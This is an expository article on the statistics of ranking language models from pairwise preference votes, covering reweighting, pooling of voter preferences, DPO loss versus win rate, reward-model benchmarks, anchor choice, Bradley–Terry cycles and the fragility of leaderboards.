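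Human voters also made mistakes, voting for the correct response 74% of the time when both models agreed that exactly one was correct. The mistaken votes are still real preferences, so a judge should reproduce them too.

Reward models can do no better than guessing on comparisons unlike those in their training. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on votes about which response was more helpful and another on votes about which was less harmful. The first correctly predicted 72.6% of new votes on helpfulness, and the second predicted 49.5% of the same votes. Voters had different instructions for the two sets, so the drop reflects a change in what counted as better as well as a change of prompts.

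In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues found that metrics trained on human ratings of translations lost much of their advantage over other metrics when scoring biomedical text, a field missing from their training data.

Disagreement between a judge and a group of annotators doesn't show which of them is wrong. Thomas and colleagues recommend comparing both with the judgments of people who know the subject and actually needed the answer. For a medical chatbot for nurses, that means having nurses judge responses to questions from their own shifts.

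### Reweighting the votes

If the sampled prompts are the right kind but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can often repair the score without collecting more votes. Let q(x) be the share of a kind of prompt in the sample and p(x) its share in the intended use. Each vote then gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 votes on each model, 20% about coding and 80% about writing, while a reader's own prompts are 80% coding and 20% writing. To match the reader's mix, each coding vote gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each writing vote a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With these weights, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.23 (0.66 against 0.43) to 0.02 (0.54 against 0.52).

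The weights make the result less precise, because it now rests mostly on 2,000 coding votes. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 10,000² / 32,500 ≈ 3,100.

The standard error of each win rate rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. B's remaining lead of 2 points is then about 1.5 times its standard error, so the evaluator can't be confident that B is better for this reader. If each model had 10,000 votes in the reader's proportions, the same lead would be nearly three times its standard error.

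Reweighting can't correct for a type of prompt that is missing from the sample. If the sample contains no Portuguese contracts, q(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Rare prompts are almost as much of a problem because they receive few votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, report that requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so 10,000 votes would include about 60 on SQL. They estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes. To get that many, Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total, which would take months.

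Reweighting by broad category assumes that the health prompts in the sample resemble those in the intended use, which may not hold. In Scale's data, healthcare professionals wrote only 11% of the health prompts. Gu and colleagues found that they asked more often about surgery and the treatment of severe psychiatric disorders, while other users asked about exercise, tiredness and skin conditions. A hospital that gave the health category more weight would mostly be giving more weight to other users' questions. The problem would be worse for a law firm, because legal professionals wrote under 4% of the law prompts.

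Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer votes in each. A reasonable check is to split the category that matters most to the reader and see whether the ranking holds in both halves. If it doesn't, the evaluator needs new prompts from the intended users.

### A ranking for each prompt

Frick and colleagues try to avoid fixed categories. They replace the output layer of a small language model so that it takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every model on the leaderboard. They train it with the same penalty as before, but the scores can now differ between prompts. Prompts about joining database tables may be too rare for a ranking of their own, but the network can learn from votes on similar tasks.

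The researchers trained versions of this network on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models and tested them on 41,507 votes they had set aside. The ordinary leaderboard predicted those votes better than a coin toss, and the best network's improvement over the leaderboard was several times larger than the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. Larger networks trained on more votes did better. These results show that one score per model leaves out much of what determines a vote.

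To rank models for a company, Frick and colleagues take the prompts from its chat history and use the network to predict how often each model would beat every other model on each prompt. They average these predicted win rates across prompts and fit ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to the averages. Averaging the scores directly would be simpler, but a few prompts with extreme predictions could then decide the order, because this would average log-odds instead of win rates.

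Ranking models separately for each prompt can also remove the need to choose one best model. For a reader with equal numbers of coding and writing prompts, A's win rate is 0.475 and B's is 0.60, but a router that sends coding prompts to A and writing prompts to B has a win rate of 0.625. In January 2025, a router built on the network took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader.

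That result shows that the predictions are useful on average for Arena's own prompts and voters. It is weaker evidence about a hospital's prompts, because the network is a learned metric and can be wrong about kinds of prompts that were rare in its training data. Checking a ranking for a single prompt directly would require many votes on that prompt. The hospital could instead run a few hundred blind comparisons across its own prompts and see whether the predicted winner wins.

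### Which people vote

The proportions of voters matter in the same way as the proportions of prompts. Suppose 70% of voters choose the long answer 40% of the time, and the other 30% choose it 90% of the time. The long answer then gets

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55

of the votes, although most people belong to the group that usually prefers the short one. If the second group made up less than 20% of voters, the short answer would win.

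An evaluator who knows each voter's group can weight each vote by the group's target share divided by its sampled share, with the same loss of precision. Showdown records the details needed for this. On Arena, an evaluator can reweight by topic or language but not by occupation or age, which Arena doesn't record.

A voter's profession seems to affect their preferences. Gu and colleagues fitted a regression to about 108,000 Showdown battles and found that adding the voter's profession significantly improved its predictions, even after controlling for the prompt's topic. With so many votes, a small effect can be statistically significant, and the test doesn't show how far any model would move in the ranking. On coding prompts, though, all four Claude 4.5 models scored higher with software engineers than with other users.

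Part of this difference may still come from the prompts. Engineers asked more about infrastructure and security, while other users asked more about AI models and spreadsheets, and questions on any of these topics can be coding questions. When voters write their own prompts, giving more weight to one kind of prompt also gives more weight to the people who write it. An evaluator could separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the people by showing engineers and other users the same responses to the same prompts.

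Different groups of voters are likely to disagree about political questions. Among Arena battles on disputed political or historical matters, *Who Defines "Best"?* found 81 with a clear winner in which one response took a side. That response won 54% of the time, with a confidence interval from 44% to 65%. These votes are too few to show whether voters as a whole prefer a model to take sides, or how the answer would change with different voters.

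### What happens when preferences are pooled

A reward model gives each response one score, so it has to combine the preferences of groups that disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but is missing from the training data, such as the voter's identity. They prove that standard training ranks responses by Borda count.

The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a voter prefers it to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, uniformly random pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. At the best fit, the predicted wins of each response must add up to its actual wins, because otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the total penalty. For every response a, this means that

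Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where r is the fitted score and p(a, b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a multiplied by the number of alternatives. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores. Ordering the responses by score therefore gives the same result as ordering them by Borda count. The full theorem also includes a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, which doesn't change the order.

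Suppose voters compare a brief letter of condolence, a warm one and a flowery one. Of these voters, 60% like the brief letter best, then the warm one, then the flowery one. The other 40% like the warm letter best, then the flowery one, then the brief one.

| Letter | Against the other letters | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% against warm, 60% against flowery | 0.60 |
| Warm | 40% against brief, 100% against flowery | 0.70 |
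| Flowery | 40% against brief, 0% against warm | 0.20 |

The reward model ranks the warm letter first, although 60% of voters prefer the brief one to it. Without the flowery letter, which is nobody's favourite, the brief letter would come first. The warm letter has the highest win rate against an opponent drawn at random from the other two, so ranking it first is correct if that is the right comparison to use.

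The rule also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group pretended to like the flowery letter more than the warm one, the Borda counts would be 0.60 for brief, 0.50 for flowery and 0.40 for warm, and their favourite, the brief letter, would win.

The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard, with models in place of the letters. The leaderboard's Bradley–Terry fit pools prompts as well as people, so the kind of prompt is also hidden context. The fit matches the Borda count exactly only if every pair of models has equal weight. Arena gives less weight to frequently shown pairs, which brings it closer to equal weighting.

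Pooling also loses information about how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are slightly annoyed by the information and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but users would vote against the information by 80 to 20. If the minority gained only 2 units each, the votes would be the same, but the average would be a loss of 0.4 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that uses only comparisons can always tell such cases apart. To do so, an evaluator would have to ask users how useful each response was, or measure what happened to them afterwards.

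Disagreement doesn't always make the pooled order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled order matches the order by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response and the noise meets mild conditions. The result might cover a voter's passing mood, but not a lasting division between rich and poor students.

Reporting results by group reveals such divisions. In the example of long and short answers, readers would see 40% and 90% instead of 55%, and could weight them by the proportions of each group among their own users. A developer might also give each group the length it usually prefers, which matches users' choices 69% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the long answer. Group results still don't determine how much weight each group deserves. They also don't solve the Pell Grant problem, because a win rate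 for low-income students measures how many of them want the information, not how much it is worth to them.

Evaluators can report only on groups they have recorded. To detect unrecorded groups, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, where a wide range indicates disagreement. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the two sets combined without labels showing which set each vote came from. An evaluator can infer from such a drop that the votes mix different standards, but still has to read the responses with the widest ranges to find out who disagrees and about what.

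## Whether the compared responses are those the models produce

An evaluator with the right prompts and the right voters can still rank models wrongly by comparing responses that the models rarely write. Prevalence-consistency requires each response to count as often as the model gives it. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, and training changes how often it gives each one:

| Response | Chance of beating the anchor | Probability before training | Probability after training |
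|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The win rate is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.43 before training and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.29 after it. Users of the trained model mostly get C, the worst response.

Now suppose the evaluator checks the model against a stored pair in which voters preferred A to B, without sampling any responses. The model passes if it gives A a higher probability than B. It fails before training (0.30 against 0.40) and passes afterwards (0.25 against 0.05). The share of stored pairs that a model passes is its ranking accuracy, which here rises from 0 to 100% while the win rate falls by 14 percentage points. Training made B much less likely, but all of the lost probability went to C, which isn't in the stored pair.

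### Training loss as an evaluation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on stored pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss falls when training multiplies the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. For a pair in which a voter preferred y₁ to y₀, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₀) / π₀(y₀) ) ] ),

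where π is the trained model's probability, π₀ is the starting model's, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

In the example, with β = 1, the loss starts at 0.693. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the anchor always gives the same response, 86% of voters prefer A to B, and the lowest possible average loss on their votes is 0.410. The trained model reaches 0.411, so its training looks almost perfect. A model with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 would have the same loss, because A would still be five times as likely as B, but its win rate would be 0.67 instead of 0.29.

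According to Zhang and Ranganath, one reason a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate is that the responses in the dataset may not be those the model now writes. Sampling the dataset's responses from the starting model doesn't solve this, because a response that the starting model never wrote can become common during training.

The other reason applies even if the evaluator samples fresh responses throughout. The loss measures how well the model's probabilities predict the votes, and no choice of h makes it an h-win rate. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, voters prefer the best of three responses to the second-best with probability 0.9, and the second-best to the worst with probability 0.6. The starting model, which is also the anchor, produces the responses, from best to worst, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. One trained model changes these to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another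 to 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199.

With β = 1, the model that usually writes the best response has a higher win rate than the other model (0.78 against 0.51), but also a higher loss (0.86 against 0.69). It has almost stopped writing the second-best response, and the loss counts this as near-certainty that voters would prefer either of the other responses. The printed example gives losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 0.54 and 0.67. These don't follow from the example's probabilities, but the conclusion is the same.

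Training loss can be more informative when the training method maximizes an estimated win rate on the model's own responses. Zhang and Ranganath used many such methods to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, and found that lower training loss went with a higher win rate on test prompts. A learned judge supplied both the preference labels and the final win rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have agreed.

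### When ranking accuracy and win rate agree

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) had already found that most models trained on preferences had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four such models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, gave the preferred response the higher probability in 40–42% of pairs. Length explains part of this, because preferred responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Correcting for length raised the figures to 53–54%, but models don't sample from length-corrected probabilities, so the corrected figures don't describe what the models write.

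DPO also rarely reverses a wrong ranking. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with it, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings had been corrected when validation loss was lowest. They prove that if the starting model gives the rejected response e^c times the probability of the preferred one, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 50, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to below 0.007. For long responses, c could well be 50, since small differences add up over hundreds of tokens.

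In one experiment comparing ranking accuracy with win rate, GPT-4 judged 500 responses from Pythia at different points in training. Both measures rose early on. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. In a further experiment, the two measures agreed better when the starting model influenced training more strongly.

This pattern makes sense if a model close to its starting point has moved little probability to responses outside the stored pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest that pushing the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses too far apart damages the model's general ability to write. Their evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and an LLM judge, so other developers can't use it to predict when the two measures will diverge. Checking a model on stored pairs takes little compute and can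 be useful early in training, but a developer should compare newly generated responses before choosing which version to release.

An evaluator can sometimes reuse old votes by reweighting them. Suppose voters had compared a random sample of the starting model's responses, including C, with the anchor's. Dividing each response's new probability by its old one gives weights of 0.83 for A, 0.125 for B and 2.33 for C, and the weighted votes correctly give the new win rate of 0.29. Reweighting works poorly for long responses. If the new model gives every token in a 500-token response a 1% higher probability, the response gets a weight of about 145, so a few votes could determine the result.

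### Reward-model benchmarks and new responses

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses and count how often it prefers the right one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only the current outputs of the model being trained, so its accuracy on other responses may mislead. A similar problem can arise on a leaderboard, where the reward model judges responses from models that may be newer than every response in the test set.

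*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished and written by real users, with responses mainly from 20 models. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, in which response length alone predicts many of the labels.

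Some of these responses are unlike what the models would normally write. For one category, the researchers rewrote the prompts to make a model give off-topic answers, then paired those answers with the original prompts. The top reward model chose correctly on 98.4% of these prompts, but on only 66.3% of prompts with a precise instruction (such as avoiding the letter u), where the wrong responses were mistakes the models made without being steered into them. The two categories also test different skills, which may explain part of the gap. Still, recognizing an off-topic answer is of little use for comparing two leading models that both stay on topic.

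Accuracy also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose a reward model's error in estimating the difference in reward between two responses follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. It will correctly order 93% of pairs whose true rewards differ by 1.5, but only 58% of pairs whose true rewards differ by 0.2. A benchmark made up of pairs with large differences is therefore a poor measure of how accurately the reward model compares responses from closely matched models.

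*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick, from four responses, the one that fits a preference expressed in the prompt. It also words each prompt in three ways with the same meaning and checks whether the reward model ranks the four responses in the same order each time. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this consistency, because a reward model may pick the right response every time and still reorder the others. On a leaderboard, this could make the ranking of models depend partly on how users phrase their requests. The benchmark measures whether a reward model follows a stated preference, which may be easier or harder than predicting an unstated one.

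### What downstream results can test

Some studies check whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy also produce better results in use. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics and programming. For each prompt, they scored the response that each of 113 reward models rated highest. The reward models' average scores on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the correlation among the best ten could be much lower.

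The result was weaker when the reward models were used for training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to similar levels, around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped much less because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different prompts.

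Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured each reward model's accuracy on the prompts used to train the language models, yet its rank correlation with the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model stood in for the true preferences, so the result may not hold for human preferences.

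They also tried giving more weight to pairs that the language model was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. That seems to count against the idea that unlikely responses are the main problem. However, the weights were probabilities corrected for length, not the rates at which the model would write the responses. A fairer test would sample new responses from each language model and measure accuracy on those.

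*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes studies, including one by Malik and colleagues, for judging final outputs by indirect measures such as unrelated question-answering tasks or a general-purpose judge. It reports that benchmark scores correlate much more strongly with results in use when the outputs are judged by criteria tailored to each user. A weak correlation may therefore result from how the outputs are judged as well as from the benchmark.

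None of these experiments tests whether a reward model ranks different language models correctly. When a reward model picks from 16 responses by one language model, a bias towards that language model's style raises all 16 scores equally and doesn't change the choice. On a leaderboard, the same bias could move that language model up several places.

Training can benefit from errors that would distort a ranking. Shang and colleagues prove that a model may get stuck on a mediocre response if it writes that response much more often than the best one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score can help the model learn the best one sooner. On a leaderboard, that error would unfairly lower the score of every model that writes the mediocre response.

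### Decoding settings

The probability of each response depends on both the model and the generation settings. The most familiar setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens, and greedy decoding always chooses the most likely one.

Suppose the starting model from the first example is compared with another model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.47, 0.05 and 0.48. If both sample from these probabilities, the other model is slightly ahead, with a win rate of 0.444 against 0.430. If both always give their most likely response, the starting model writes B and wins 40% of the time, while the other writes C and wins 10%. Both results are correct, but each applies only when the models are used with that way of choosing responses.

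*GOPO* (2026) uses an LLM judge to compare responses from models trained with two methods, GOPO and GRPO, at the same points in training and at three temperatures. In 8 of the 14 comparisons on general chat prompts during the first 70% of training, GOPO was ahead at one temperature and behind at another. At one point in training, its win rate was 57% at a temperature of 0.1 and 47% at 0.9. Most of the differences were only a few points, so some of these reversals may be noise. On summaries, GOPO was never behind at any temperature.

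Using different settings for two models can also determine their ranking. In the A, B and C example, sampling from the starting model while decoding the other model greedily would give win rates of 0.43 and 0.10, although the rates are nearly equal when the evaluator samples from both. The evaluator should give each model the settings it will have in the product, even if they differ between models. These include anything else that changes the output, such as the system prompt, the length limit and the amount of reasoning allowed.

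Even when models run at the same temperature, the evaluator has to decide whether their random choices should be independent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares independent generation with a method in which both models use the same random numbers to choose tokens. GPT-4o judged their responses to Arena prompts. Using the same random numbers increased ties between an 8-billion-parameter model and a version of it compressed to 8 bits by 24%. The two ranked joint first with independent generation, but the ranking changed when they used the same random numbers.

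Similar models often make the same choices when they use the same random numbers. Suppose two identical models each write a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise. With independent generation, each wins 25% of comparisons and they tie in the other 50%. With shared random numbers, they always tie, so each has a win rate of zero if ties don't count. Sharing random numbers therefore takes more wins from a model that resembles many of its competitors than from one that resembles none. Counting a tie as half a win removes the difference in this example, but sharing random numbers can still change the result in other cases because it changes which responses are compared with each other. Zhang and Ranganath define the win rate using independent responses.

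### How many responses to sample

Sampling several responses per prompt and keeping only the best one changes what the win rate measures, while counting them all equally does not. In the A, B and C example, the model has a win rate of 0.43 before training and 0.29 afterwards. If an evaluator samples ten responses and keeps the best, the win rates become 0.79 and 0.77, because even the trained model will usually write A at least once in ten attempts. The smaller gap is correct for a product that generates ten responses and reliably shows users the best one, but it hides most of the decline for a product that generates only one.

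If every response counts, an evaluator with a limited number of votes should usually spread them over more prompts. Suppose a model's overall win rate is 50%, and its win rates on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 1.6 points if each vote is on a response to a different prompt, and about 2.9 points if the votes are on ten fresh responses to each of 100 prompts. Collecting ten votes on a single response to each of the 100 prompts would increase the error further, because an unusually good or bad response would affect all ten votes.

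Repeated sampling is more useful when the prompts are fixed. A company whose chatbot answers the same 100 questions every day doesn't need to estimate how it would do on other questions. With ten fresh responses to each question, its standard error would be about 1.4 points.

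## The choice of opponent and the combination of comparisons into one ranking

A win rate describes how a model does against a particular anchor, so changing the anchor can reverse a ranking even when the evaluator samples the right responses to the right prompts. Suppose a steady model has a reward of 0 on every prompt, while an uneven model has a reward of 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest. A weak anchor has a reward of −2 on every prompt, and a strong anchor has a reward of 2. If the Bradley–Terry model holds on each prompt, the win rates are as follows.

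| Opponent | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak anchor | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Strong anchor | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Each other | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The steady model beats the weak anchor on almost every prompt, while the uneven model only ties with it on half of them. Against the strong anchor, the steady model loses on almost every prompt, while the uneven model is competitive on its better half of the prompts. The voters are perfectly consistent, and each ranking is correct for its anchor. The anchor couldn't change the order if one model had the higher reward on every prompt.

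A company that wants to replace its old chatbot should compare the candidates with that chatbot. A public leaderboard has no natural opponent, so its operator has to choose one or combine comparisons against many opponents.

### How far rankings move with the anchor

Evaluators who use LLM judges often save money by comparing every model with a single anchor model. With 22 models, this takes 21 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 231. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to compare 22 models on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts, with each model in turn as the anchor, and repeated this with five judges.

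With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the reported rank correlations imply that the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full set of comparisons. The worst anchor, OpenAI's o3, ordered about 21 pairs differently. As the strongest model, o3 beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did little to distinguish its opponents. The weakest models made poor anchors for the opposite reason, and the best anchors came from the middle of the ranking.

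Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. An evaluator needs about 617 informative prompts to detect that one model does better on 55% of them. That means about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

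Some of the reversed pairs are therefore probably noise, which more prompts would remove. Others may be real differences in how models perform against a strong opponent, as with the steady and uneven models, and more prompts would confirm them. The correlations don't separate these causes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling anchor when there is no natural one, which is good advice when the goal is precision. But an evaluator who wants to know which model is most likely to beat o3 should keep o3 as the anchor and use more prompts.

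The anchor also affected how well the judge's ranking agreed with Arena's human ranking. The judge ordered about 21% of model pairs differently from Arena when the anchor was Qwen3 32B, which gave the best agreement, and 34% when it was o3. The judge's errors and the benchmark's unusual mix of prompts contribute to both figures, but they can't easily explain the difference, because the judge and the prompts were the same for both anchors.

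In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 anchors. On average, the rankings from two different anchors placed 61% of the models in the same position. Matching exact positions is a demanding test, since moving one model up four places changes the positions of five models.

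### Cycles

Xu and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They examined four sets of three models. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4–8% of prompts, most often when the three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21–23% of prompts, compared with 25% for a judge that picks every winner by tossing a coin.

Position bias caused much of this. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44% compared with choosing an order at random. But it also produced some cycles on prompts where the order of responses never changed its choice. Asking it to reason before the verdict reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles, so the remedy that Chen, Wei and colleagues found for self-preference may make cycles more common. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.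 Because prompting had limited gains, *ELSPR* (2025) tries to remove inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, with both orders shown, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that GPT-4-Turbo should beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. The judge may still be consistent, because win rates averaged over different prompts needn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula even if the judge follows it on each prompt. Both judges are old, so cycles may be less frequent with current ones.

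Cycles can arise from human votes even if every voter is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward model can represent these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

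A mix of prompts can also produce a cycle. Suppose the models rank A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on letters, and C, A, B on mathematics. A beats B on two of the three topics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Separate rankings by topic would then be more informative than any combined ranking.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit does with a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. If each pair is compared equally often, every model wins half of its comparisons, and the fit gives all three the same score.

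Now suppose that A meets B ten times as often as the other pairs meet. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. Writing a, b and c for the scores and σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the condition for C is

σ(c − a) + σ(c − b) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1,

which holds only if c is halfway between a and b. The condition for A is

10σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 10 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 7.3,

which gives a − b ≈ 0.71. The order is therefore A, C, B. The fit predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, which is close to the truth. It also predicts that A beats C and that C beats B, each 59% of the time, although C and B respectively win 70% of those battles. The fit has the wrong winner in two of the three pairs because those pairs supply few of the votes.

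| Pair that meets ten times as often | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| None | Three-way tie |
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

The voters have the same preferences in every row, so the schedule alone determines which model comes first. Collecting more votes on the same schedule makes the evaluator more confident in whichever order that schedule produces.

This can happen without a cycle, too. If model i meets model j in n(i, j) battles and wins a share p(i, j) of them, the best fit satisfies

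Σⱼ n(i, j) · σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = Σⱼ n(i, j) · p(i, j)

for every model i, where θ stands for the scores. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the true scores make each term on the left equal the matching term on the right, so they solve the equations for any schedule. If it is false, no scores match every pair. Errors on some pairs have to cancel errors on others, and the numbers of battles determine how they cancel.

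*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) states this dependence as a proposition about reward models and credits the point to earlier work by Munos and colleagues. In its example, voters like two responses equally, but most of the data compare one of them with a third response, and the rarely compared response gets the wrong score. More votes would fix this if the Bradley–Terry model were true and the only problem were a shortage of data, but they wouldn't fix it in the cycle. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that fitting all votes together converges to the true scores, under the same condition that true scores exist.

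Arena gives less weight to pairs it shows often, which reduces the effect of the schedule. This matters when some developers' models appear more often than others. In the example, weighting the three pairs equally would restore the tie. But equal weights are still a choice of anchor, because they compare each model with an even mixture of the others on the list.

A Bradley–Terry fit can't remove the effect of a single anchor. If every model is compared only with the anchor, the fit reproduces each win rate exactly and so ranks the models by win rate. This perfect fit isn't evidence that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, because testing the assumption requires comparisons between the other models.

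### When more data strengthens the disagreement

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, give an example in which a Bradley–Terry ranking disagrees with average performance however much data the evaluator collects. They study robots, whose progress on a task can be scored from 0 to 1. Three control programs have the following results:

- P scores 1 on 30% of trials and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.30.
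- Q scores 1 on 70% of trials and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.70.
- R scores 0.8 on half of the trials and 0.9 on the other half, for an average of 0.85.

In each comparison, the program with the higher score wins, and a coin flip settles ties. Q beats R 70% of the time, because Q wins whenever it finishes the task. Q and R each beat P 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry order is therefore Q, R, P, although R makes the most progress on average. More data shrinks the confidence intervals and makes the evaluator more certain that Q is ahead. Badithela and colleagues also tried a variant of the method with 1,000 comparisons per run. In five of six runs, it confidently put the averages in the wrong order, and in the other it left the order undecided.

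Q ranks first because it wins most of its comparisons, and as a statement about preference that ranking is correct. The schedule didn't cause this result, and there is no cycle. But the comparisons don't record that Q wins by a little and loses by a lot. Someone who wants a robot that gets as far as possible on average should therefore choose R, while Q suits someone who wants the program more likely to do better than its rival on a given task.

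Badithela and colleagues accept that comparisons are useful where there is no common scale, as in football or on Chatbot Arena. For language models, whether a common scale exists depends on the task. An evaluator who can count how many tests a program passes should average those counts if they are what matters. For letters of condolence, an evaluator may have nothing to use except people's choices.

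### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A narrow lead can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, developed a quick way to look for such votes. They estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, remove the votes that most support the current order, and refit the scores to see whether the order changes. The method can miss a small set of decisive votes, but the refit confirms any set it finds.

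Removing two of the 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena changed first place from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. The second-place version had lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, and removing those losses put it first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* attributes the two losses to the original leader, but removing a leader's losses would only have extended its lead.

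Upsets like these have a strong effect because a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to how surprising it is. If the fit gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as a loss in an even match.

| Human votes | Total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
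| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

In the last column, confidence intervals determine which models share first place. Any change to that group counts, including a new model joining it, so the number can be lower than the number needed to replace the leader.

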